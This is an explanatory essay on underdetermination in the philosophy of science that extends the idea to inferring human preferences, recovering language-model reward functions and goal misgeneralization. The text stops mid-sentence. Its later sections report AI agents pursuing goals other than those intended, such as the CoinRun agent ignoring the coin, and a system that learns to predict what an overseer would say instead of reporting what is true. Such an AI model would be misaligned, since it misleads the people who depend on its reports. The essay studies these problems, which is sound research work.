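# Underdetermination of theory by evidence, and what training data cannot fix

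## What underdetermination means and how far it reaches

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it is not enough to settle which of several incompatible theories to believe. For example, many different curves pass through the same two points on a graph, so the points alone can't settle which curve is right. Philosophers of science usually trace the problem to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it from physics to all beliefs in 1951.

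Suppose that someone has measured a quantity y at two values of x and found the points (0,0) and (1,1). The line y = x passes through both. So does every curve of the form

y = x + k·x(x − 1),

whatever number k stands for, because the added term is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. Elsewhere the curves part company. At x = 2 the line predicts 2, while the curve with k = 5 predicts 12. If a measurement there comes out at 2, every member of the family except the line is finished. But the curves y = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2) go through all three points, and at x = 3 the one with k = 5 predicts 33 where the line predicts 3. A fourth point removes most of those and lets in another family. Each measurement eliminates infinitely many rivals and leaves infinitely many standing. Most people would draw the straight line anyway, and sensibly, but their preference for it does not come from the points.

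The tie between the line and the curve with k = 5 is a case of transient underdetermination, in which the rivals fit the existing evidence equally well but differ on observations still to be made. If an instrument could take readings only at whole-number values of x, however, no amount of data from it would separate y = x from y = x + k·sin(πx), because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. With this instrument, the two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they agree on every possible observation and not only on those made so far.

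Rival theories must also actually conflict. *Underdetermination in Science*, a survey of the debate written with ethics in mind, gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two forecasters who use different scales may report different numbers without disagreeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that scientists rarely test a fundamental hypothesis by fitting curves to data points, so the mathematics of curve fitting proves nothing by itself about physics or biology. The case for underdetermination in science has to rest on how scientists test theories.

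### Duhem's two arguments

Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses a famous test in optics. Newton and his followers thought that light was a stream of tiny projectiles. From this and further assumptions about how transparent bodies attract and repel the projectiles, they derived that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory of Huygens, Young and Fresnel implied the reverse. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, and Léon Foucault found a workable method. His apparatus used a turning mirror to form two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish, whose relative position showed that light had travelled more slowly in water than in air.

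Arago expected such a result to finish off the projectiles. Duhem replied that nobody had derived the prediction from the projectiles alone. If H is the hypothesis under test and A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions (the further assumptions needed to draw a testable prediction from a theory), then the reasoning runs:

If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an outcome O, and O does not happen, then at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

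Nothing more follows logically. A physicist who wanted to keep the theory that light consists of projectiles could change the account of how water acts on them. Duhem was sure that physicists would have succeeded in this if they had cared to try.

That is easy to claim about a repair nobody had made. Another of his examples is stronger because someone had found a different assumption to blame. F. E. Neumann had assumed that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that light and dark bands should then appear under certain conditions. He produced the conditions, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré noticed that Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. If it depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the experiment.

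A failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Philosophers now call this holist underdetermination. Duhem thought a physicist with a failing theory is more like a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole patient, than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one.

Duhem's other argument assumes that everything in Newton's optics is certain except the claim that light consists of projectiles, so that Foucault's result does refute that claim. Even then, the result does not prove the wave theory. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but two competing physical hypotheses may leave many other possibilities, and a physicist can never be sure of having listed them all. So no experiment can be crucial in the sense of proving a theory by refuting its competitor.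 Duhem's example of a third possibility was James Clerk Maxwell's account of light as a periodic electrical disturbance, which is not ideal because Maxwell's disturbance is still a wave. A better example emerged in the twentieth century, when physicists came to describe light as having the character of both waves and particles.

Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the same body of evidence supports two or more rival theories. In holist underdetermination, we can't tell which assumption is to blame for a failed prediction. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A physicist who knew which assumption was to blame would still not know whether another theory fits the evidence equally well. Even if she also knew that there was no other theory, she would not know which assumption was wrong when the next prediction failed.

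Astronomers met the holist problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, they kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong in this case, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Duhem trusted scientists' "good sense" to decide when to abandon a hypothesis, but scientists whose good sense led them to propose a new planet for Uranus would have proposed one for Mercury too. Further observation settled both cases, though Mercury's also required a theory that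 did not yet exist.

### Quine's extension

Duhem limited his argument to physics. He thought a physiologist could cut a nerve and look at what happens, although he conceded that even a physiologist who reads a thermometer relies on a good deal of physics. Quine (1951) dropped this restriction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He pictured everything a person believes, from local geography to mathematics and logic, as one fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience contradicts the fabric, something in it has to change, but we have a great deal of choice about what.

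Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but walks down it and sees none, would naturally give up the belief. But they could keep it by supposing that they took a wrong turn or were hallucinating. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if the believer makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. He added that no statement is safe from revision. Some people had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, the logical law that either a statement or its denial is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

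Quine thought that people choosing among these options tend to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible, which he called conservatism, and look for simple laws. That is why nobody gives up logic when a house isn't where they expected it. He called these considerations pragmatic, but he did not mean to contrast them with evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later wrote that revising beliefs in this way is basically what evidence is.

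In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had confused what is logically possible with what is rationally defensible. Anyone can make a theory compatible with awkward evidence by dropping the auxiliary assumptions that connect the two, but this usually also sacrifices explanations and empirical support. Laudan also separated two claims that admirers of Quine tend to conflate: that every theory has some rival with equal support, and that all its rivals have equal support. The second claim implies that the evidence supports a flat earth as strongly as a round one, and only that claim would make scientific method useless.

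Quine's defenders reply that the rules of good reasoning Laudan appeals to are also part of the fabric of belief and could be revised, so he begs the question if he takes them for granted. Laudan therefore needs more argument than he hoped, but the reply does not make a flat earth any more credible. Someone who reasons by the present rules needs a reason to abandon them, and the mere fact that they could be abandoned does not provide one.

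### Laudan and Leplin against empirical equivalence

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin addressed the contrastive problem in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Many philosophers had accepted that every successful theory has empirically equivalent rivals, and inferred that no evidence could justify believing one of them over the others. Laudan and Leplin rejected both the premise and the inference.

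They argued against the premise from three claims that they considered fairly uncontroversial. First, what scientists can observe changes with their knowledge and instruments. Second, scientists generally need auxiliary assumptions to derive observable predictions from a theory. Third, the available auxiliary assumptions change as scientists discard old ones and acquire new ones. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observable consequences. Those consequences must include the ones that follow only with the help of auxiliaries, because scientists test theories mainly on such predictions. The set of consequences therefore grows whenever a new instrument makes something observable or new knowledge permits a new derivation, and it shrinks whenever scientists reject an auxiliary that a derivation needed. So any judgement of equivalence is relative to the science of its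 day, and later science may overturn it. For example, the straight line and the sine curve were equivalent only until somebody built an instrument that could measure at x = ½.

Laudan and Leplin tried this out on an example from Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe is at rest in absolute space or moves through it at a constant velocity. Laudan and Leplin imagined that physicists discover a new particle, the "bason", which absolute motion produces. Counting basons would then reveal the motion. They admitted, though, that a determined opponent could make the predictions match again. Basons would seem to refute a universe at rest, but its defender could say that absolute motion produces antibasons, which destroy basons, so basons turn up because the universe is not moving. The defender has to stipulate how many basons there are, which makes the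 patched theory a worse explanation, but its predictions are still the same as its rival's.

So Laudan and Leplin fell back on the point that the only reason for calling the two theories equivalent was Newtonian mechanics, which might be false. It did turn out to be false, though relativity did away with absolute rest instead of detecting it. This point supports only their modest claim that no general argument can guarantee equivalence in advance. They allowed that real cases of equivalence may exist.

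Laudan and Leplin argued that an observation may support one theory more than another even if both have the same observable consequences, because the observations that support a theory are not the same set as the observations it implies.

Evidence can support a hypothesis even if the hypothesis does not imply that evidence. The theory of continental drift implies that every region of the earth once had a different climate. It also implies that in any region the magnetism of old iron-bearing rocks is aligned differently from that of the region's rocks today. In the 1950s and 1960s geologists collected impressive evidence of the magnetic change. The claim about climate implies nothing about magnetism, but the magnetic evidence still supports it, because that evidence supports drift, and drift implies the claim about climate. Indirect support of this kind can favor one of two empirically equivalent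 hypotheses. Suppose A and B are empirically equivalent, and a broader theory T implies A but not B. If T also implies C, and observation bears C out, then the observation supports T and through it A, but not B.

Conversely, a hypothesis may imply a result that is no evidence for it. In Laudan and Leplin's example, a televangelist maintains that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. He cites a study in which 1,000 boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, had to read scripture from age seven to sixteen, and all of them had reached puberty by the end. His hypothesis predicts this result, but the boys would have reached puberty by then without reading scripture.

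### The replies

Defenders of underdetermination can accept that a single theory has no fixed set of observable consequences, because those depend on auxiliary assumptions, and compare whole systems of belief instead, auxiliaries included. They would then claim that equivalent total systems can contain different accounts of, say, light or space. This also somewhat weakens the argument from continental drift, which favored A over B by fitting A into something broader, since a total system has nothing broader to fit into. But the new claim is much harder to believe. Van Fraassen's drifting universe shows how easy it is to find an equivalent for one theory, but it gives little reason to think that two different total systems would agree about everything observable.

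Another answer is that breaking ties may not help, because belief in a theory is hard to justify as long as the theory always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival keeps changing. That is correct, but we would need a reason to expect a steady supply of rivals, and the single example of a drifting universe gives us little reason to expect one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two better cases from cosmology, which John Earman offered in 1993. In the first, Newton's theory, which has a gravitational field, makes the same predictions as a theory with curved spacetime and no gravitational field. The second comes from general relativity, which permits universes that differ in their global topology, roughly their overall shape. Even an idealised observer who lived forever could not tell some of these universes apart, because signals from the regions that would distinguish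 them never arrive. Earman suspected that only a lack of imagination prevents philosophers from seeing such cases everywhere.

Most of his colleagues are not persuaded. The convincing examples all come from one highly mathematical part of physics, and many share Philip Kitcher's view that there is nothing to worry about until someone produces a rival theory. The philosopher John Norton, in *Uniqueness*, thinks the general thesis is so poorly grounded that it should be called the "underdetermination conjecture". In some examples, one can also treat the disputed point as surplus and restate the theory without it. A Newtonian, for instance, can decline to give the universe an absolute velocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warns that such a restatement may not always be possible, and Earman's universes look like a hard case because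 the shape of the universe is a substantive part of cosmology.

Laudan and Leplin claimed too much when they declared the thesis of underdetermination refuted, because they showed how evidence could favour one of two equivalent theories but not that such evidence will turn up. H. A. Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, for example, make the same predictions about moving rods and clocks. Lorentz held that motion through an undetectable ether shortens the rods and slows the clocks, while Einstein did without the ether. General relativity, which has independent evidence in its favour, grew out of Einstein's theory and has no use for Lorentz's ether. It therefore gives us a reason to prefer Einstein's theory, in the way that Laudan and Leplin describe, but nobody could have known in 1905 that such a reason would emerge.

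### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Some philosophers have proposed general methods for constructing empirically equivalent rivals to theories. André Kukla's method takes any theory T and forms the rival claim that all T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that this is a version of Descartes' demon, a being that feeds people false experiences. It casts the same doubt on tables as on electrons, so it raises no special problem for science. Stanford concludes that nobody has made a general case for empirically equivalent rivals. He also thinks that evidence can underdetermine theories without them.

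Stanford's argument requires only transient underdetermination that keeps recurring. The evidence available when Aristotle's mechanics was dominant also supported Descartes's mechanics. Likewise, the evidence available in Descartes's time also supported Newton's theory, and the evidence available in Newton's time also supported modern physics. At each stage, scientists found their theory better than the competitors they knew of, but they couldn't compare it with the theory that would replace it, because nobody had conceived that theory yet. Stanford finds the same pattern in biology, in the history of theories about inheritance and how organisms are generated. He infers that today's theories probably also have well-supported rivals that nobody has imagined. John Stuart Mill suspected this in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that there might be a thousand hypotheses as good as the known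 ones that human minds are unfitted to conceive.

Stanford concedes that this argument from the historical record is not a proof. Its weak point is the step from past scientists to present ones, who may have searched the possibilities more thoroughly than the Aristotelians did. Still, it needs much weaker assumptions than the argument from empirical equivalence, and it locates the difficulty in knowing which observations to make. Rivals that are not empirically equivalent make different predictions, so in principle an observation can separate them. But scientists choose observations partly by asking where the known theories disagree, and that can't tell them where to look for evidence of a rival nobody has conceived.

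The same question arises about a person's preferences, the goals that AI systems learn, and what happens inside those systems. Stating it requires a few terms from machine learning, which makes programs by fitting them to data. A policy is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes in each situation. A thermostat's policy might be to turn on the heating whenever the room is below 18 degrees. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants or what they are training it for. The training distribution is the range of situations from which a system's training examples come, like the few values of x that supplied the points on the graph. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well. A method that always drew the straightest available curve would have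 a bias towards y = x. Something is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one answer. Even infinitely many readings at whole numbers do not identify a curve, but two readings are enough if something else guarantees that the curve is a straight line.

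## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, a researcher starts with a policy, or with recordings of someone following one, and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. Researchers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving, among other things, because even a cooperative driver may find it hard to describe her aims.

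Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and following its policy π from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Then π is optimal exactly when

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a,

so that no single departure from the policy would pay. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality on the unknown rewards, and usually infinitely many reward functions satisfy them all.

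Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part an experimenter can remove. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also set aside the agent whose reward is the same everywhere, because such an agent might do anything and so no experiment can rule it out.

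Some of this underdetermination is transient, meaning that more evidence can remove it. Suppose a mouse always runs to cheese rather than water, and to water rather than an empty box. This gives the order of its preferences but not how far apart they are. Since the scale is arbitrary, let the cheese be worth 1, the empty box 0, and the water some unknown w in between. The experimenter builds a maze in which one corridor leads to water and the other has an even chance of leading to cheese or the empty box. If the mouse chooses the water, w is at least ½. A second maze, with a three in four chance of cheese, shows whether w is above or below ¾, and ten such mazes fix w to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can arrange any environment on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a few experiments to recover the whole reward function, up to the arbitrary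 choice of scale.

All this assumes that the mouse makes no mistakes in pursuing what it wants. If it overestimates its chances of getting cheese, the same choices imply a different value of w.

### Unknown irrationality

People misjudge odds and much else, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner p maps reward functions to policies and includes all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside other difficulties, they assume the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

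Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p (a map from reward functions to policies) gives p(R) = π. The planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. So even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Philosophers of science had trouble finding convincing cases of empirical equivalence, but here it is easy to pair any two reward functions with planners that produce the same behaviour.

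Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee. She may be rational, with rewards R(tea) = 1 and R(coffee) = −1, or she may be anti-rational and always pick what she likes least, with R(tea) = −1 and R(coffee) = 1. Both explanations predict that she will always choose tea. Asking her doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about how her answers relate to her wants. An assistant that accepted the second explanation and maximized that reward would serve her coffee. If the first explanation is true, she gets a reward of −1 when she could have had 1. Regret is the difference between the reward from the best policy and the reward from the chosen one. Here it is 2, the maximum for a single choice when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

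The same construction works for any agent. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits any behaviour that (p, R) fits.

An assistant might hope to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how well this can go. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

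max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π if R is the true reward. In words, some reward function makes the assistant's policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. To see why, take the reward function R′ under which the gap between the best and worst policies is widest, and call the gap D. The assistant's policy earns something between the two. Its regret under R′ is its distance from the top of the gap, and its regret under −R′ is its distance from the bottom. The two distances add up to D, so one of them is at least D/2. For the tea drinker D is 2, and an assistant that tosses a coin between tea and coffee has an expected regret of 1 under either explanation. Without an assumption about her rationality, it cannot guarantee anything better.

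### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational tea drinker hypothesis as silly. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, is the natural way to make this precise. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis more probability the shorter its program is, so it favours the straight line y = x over the curve y = x + 5x(x − 1).

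Applied to people, it favours some very odd hypotheses. Three "degenerate" pairs fit any policy π:

- (p_π, 0): she wants nothing, and her planner simply outputs π.
- (p_g, R_π): R_π gives 1 to whatever action π picks and 0 to every other, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants exactly what she does, at every moment.
- (−p_g, −R_π): she dislikes everything she does and is perfectly perverse about it.

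If somebody swaps the labels on her tins and she makes coffee by mistake, the second pair implies that she wanted coffee. An assistant that maximized R_π would repeat all her errors.

These pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Take any pair (p, R) that fits. Applying p to R gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a small addition. Another small addition turns π into any of the three degenerate pairs. Writing K for complexity,

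K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(p, R) + a little more.

The negated pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) because it differs only by two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs of both results depend on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They call a language reasonable if the operations in the argument, such as negating a planner or turning a policy into R_π, add no more than a small constant to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages plausibly meet this condition, though nobody has a general account of which languages count as reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help the simplicity prior identify the true pair, since the planner that outputs π takes about as long to run as π does.

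They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a person, the one most of us would accept, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, human bias is intricate. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person from day to day, so any particular account involves many arbitrary choices. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

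These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but it could still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. If people act by pursuing their wants through flawed reasoning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs, which have to be built from that behaviour, would then be slightly longer. The arguments for the conjecture also seem to apply to physics. One could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that everything happens as it did, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless to physicists. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the sensible pair also implies, for every situation, how far the person falls short of what she wants, and that this information goes well beyond her behaviour. The conjecture is still open, because whether the shortest account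 of the behaviour already contains this information depends on how brains work.

The negated pair is a more serious problem, because it remains even if the conjecture is false. A program that picks the largest number in a list is no shorter than one that picks the smallest. Physical theories can also contain pointless double negations, but these are harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, points out that if two theories of gravity make all the same predictions, we can use either. But someone who wants to help the tea drinker has to do more than predict their behaviour. They also have to choose between R and −R, which rank the drinks in opposite orders.

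### Assumptions that do the work

People guess each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann propose finding a small set of them and using data to infer the rest.

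Looking inside the agent might help somewhat. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This illustrates Laudan and Leplin's point that equivalence depends on what one can observe. But the check works only if we know which part of the algorithm represents the cards, and we don't have that kind of labelling for Alice's brain.

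*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the more radical claim that an agent's having preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we adopt for some purpose. It feels like a fact because humans instinctively interpret one another in the same way. If so, there is no hidden truth for better evidence to reveal, only the assumptions we make. But one can accept the need for assumptions without accepting this claim. The theorem shows that behaviour does not determine what the tea drinker wants, but there could still be something that she wants.

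Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little a program can assume about human biases and still infer preferences from behaviour. They illustrate the danger of misreading behaviour with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that wrongly attributed this to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

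Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some agents were optimal. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or tempted by small rewards on the way to larger ones, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The average was 2.6 per cent with no further assumption. It was 86.4 per cent when they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then let it adjust to the demonstrations. Simply assuming an optimal agent gave 67 per cent, and assuming one that makes random mistakes gave 79.7 per cent.

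The version without the assumption of near-optimality was better at predicting what the agents would do. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly in grids with new walls, against 64 per cent for the version that began with that assumption. So it had learned the behaviour well but had hardly learned the preferences, as one would expect from the theorem. The good results obtained with the assumption may not carry over to people, because Shah and colleagues built nearly all of their agents to be fairly competent, which made near-optimality roughly true by design.

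### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Suppose we do settle on a model of how people act on their preferences. Several reward functions will usually still fit, but we may not need to choose between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the data as a function f of the true reward and the intended use as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if

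f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

that is, if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in use. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from.

But a person's behaviour in one environment may not show what they would do in another. For example, a vending machine might dispense tea or coffee with equal probability. A customer who values each drink at 1 would use it in the same way as a customer who values tea at 11 and coffee at −9, because both get 1 on average. If the machine runs out of tea, the first customer should keep pressing the button, while the second should walk away. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, and the new environment changes where actions lead, the old data may leave the rewards of those actions completely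 unconstrained. Data from several environments would help, as with the mouse, but only if the model of the customer is right.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour without errors. They ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong inferred preferences or to very wrong ones. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

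In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) calculate how much error this ambiguity can cause. They consider every reward function that fits the feedback and choose the answer whose worst-case error is smallest. In their illustration, a simulated person called Alice values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible answers run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program answers with the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits could double that maximum error. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which way Alice would rather steer, and a method that returned a single reward function would hide this. The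 0.82 limit depends on assumptions about how Alice's feedback reflects her preferences. Without them, every reward function would fit and the program could only guess.

### Recovering the objectives of language models

Since 2024 researchers have also applied these methods to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. In experiments the researchers know the reward model, so they can compare what they infer with it.

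Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, inferred reward functions from the behaviour of two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with about 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. But when they saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model, eight of the saved functions did similarly well while distributing their scores differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because it may reflect the range of human preferences. That seems generous, since all the candidates were fitted to the behaviour of one model, and their variety shows that this fit does not determine which of them is correct.

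Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a model's responses before and after training. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's response from other responses to the same prompt, and used the network's scores as their estimate of the reward. The scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward, and new models trained on the recovered reward were about evenly matched with the originals. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same change in behaviour, and claim only to have found one that explains it faithfully. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and it can flag unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred objective should not be trusted.

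Assumptions about the planner are easier to defend for language models than for people. Beigi and colleagues assume that the higher a response's reward, the more likely training made it. Developers know that they trained the model to raise its score, which rules out the negated pair, a planner that minimises the negated reward. But knowing how a model was trained does not establish what goal it learned. A model that had learned a different goal but gave the same responses to the same prompts would yield the same recovered reward.

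## Which goal a system learns from its training data

Two agents with different goals can earn the same reward throughout training and still behave differently afterwards. Suppose a designer trains an agent on a reward function R, and another function R′ has the same best actions as R in every situation that comes up in training. An agent that pursues R′ earns full reward, so training does not correct its goal. When the agent later meets a situation where the best actions under R and R′ differ, it may use the skills it has learned to pursue R′.

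Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, though both goals fit its training. It differs from incompetence, in which a system does nothing sensible in new situations. It also differs from a badly chosen reward, because it can happen even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand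 end earned the same reward. After training an agent on 100,000 such levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where the coin had moved, while an agent that chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

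Two wrong goals, going right and reaching the end wall, both fitted the agent's training. To test which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there, while the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training had therefore produced a different wrong goal in each part of the network.

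This is transient underdetermination, like the tie between the straight line and the curve, and a small amount of the right data largely removed it. Agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test when it had been placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. It was enough for the training data to include some situations in which the two goals required different actions, even if the data did not cover every later situation.

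In another game, the wrong goal was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the position of the cheese vary within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer earned full reward, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. How well a goal fits the training data therefore does not fully explain whether an agent learns it.

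### What breaks the tie

Inductive bias explains the rest. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is easier to learn, for example because it offers more frequent feedback. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. The number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and it learned to collect keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to pick up keys it didn't need.

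Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each containing one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to reach a single object, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. No training maze had offered such a choice, yet the agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

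Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents also kept valuing their first object's features after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's other feature gained much less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly, even though the two tasks were the same.

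These regularities may not hold elsewhere. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did in that test.

### The impossibility theorems

The designers of CoinRun know where the coin is, so they can always reward the right behaviour. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider developers who want an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things they cannot check. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. Even if all the labels are right, the system may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly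 in training, but they would label code differently when its bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the developers most need help.

Friedl and colleagues describe training by an objective U and a set S of training situations. The training is ambiguous between U and another objective Ũ if the two have the same best policies in every situation in S. They call this goal-environment ambiguity, and their Lemma 1 draws the consequence:

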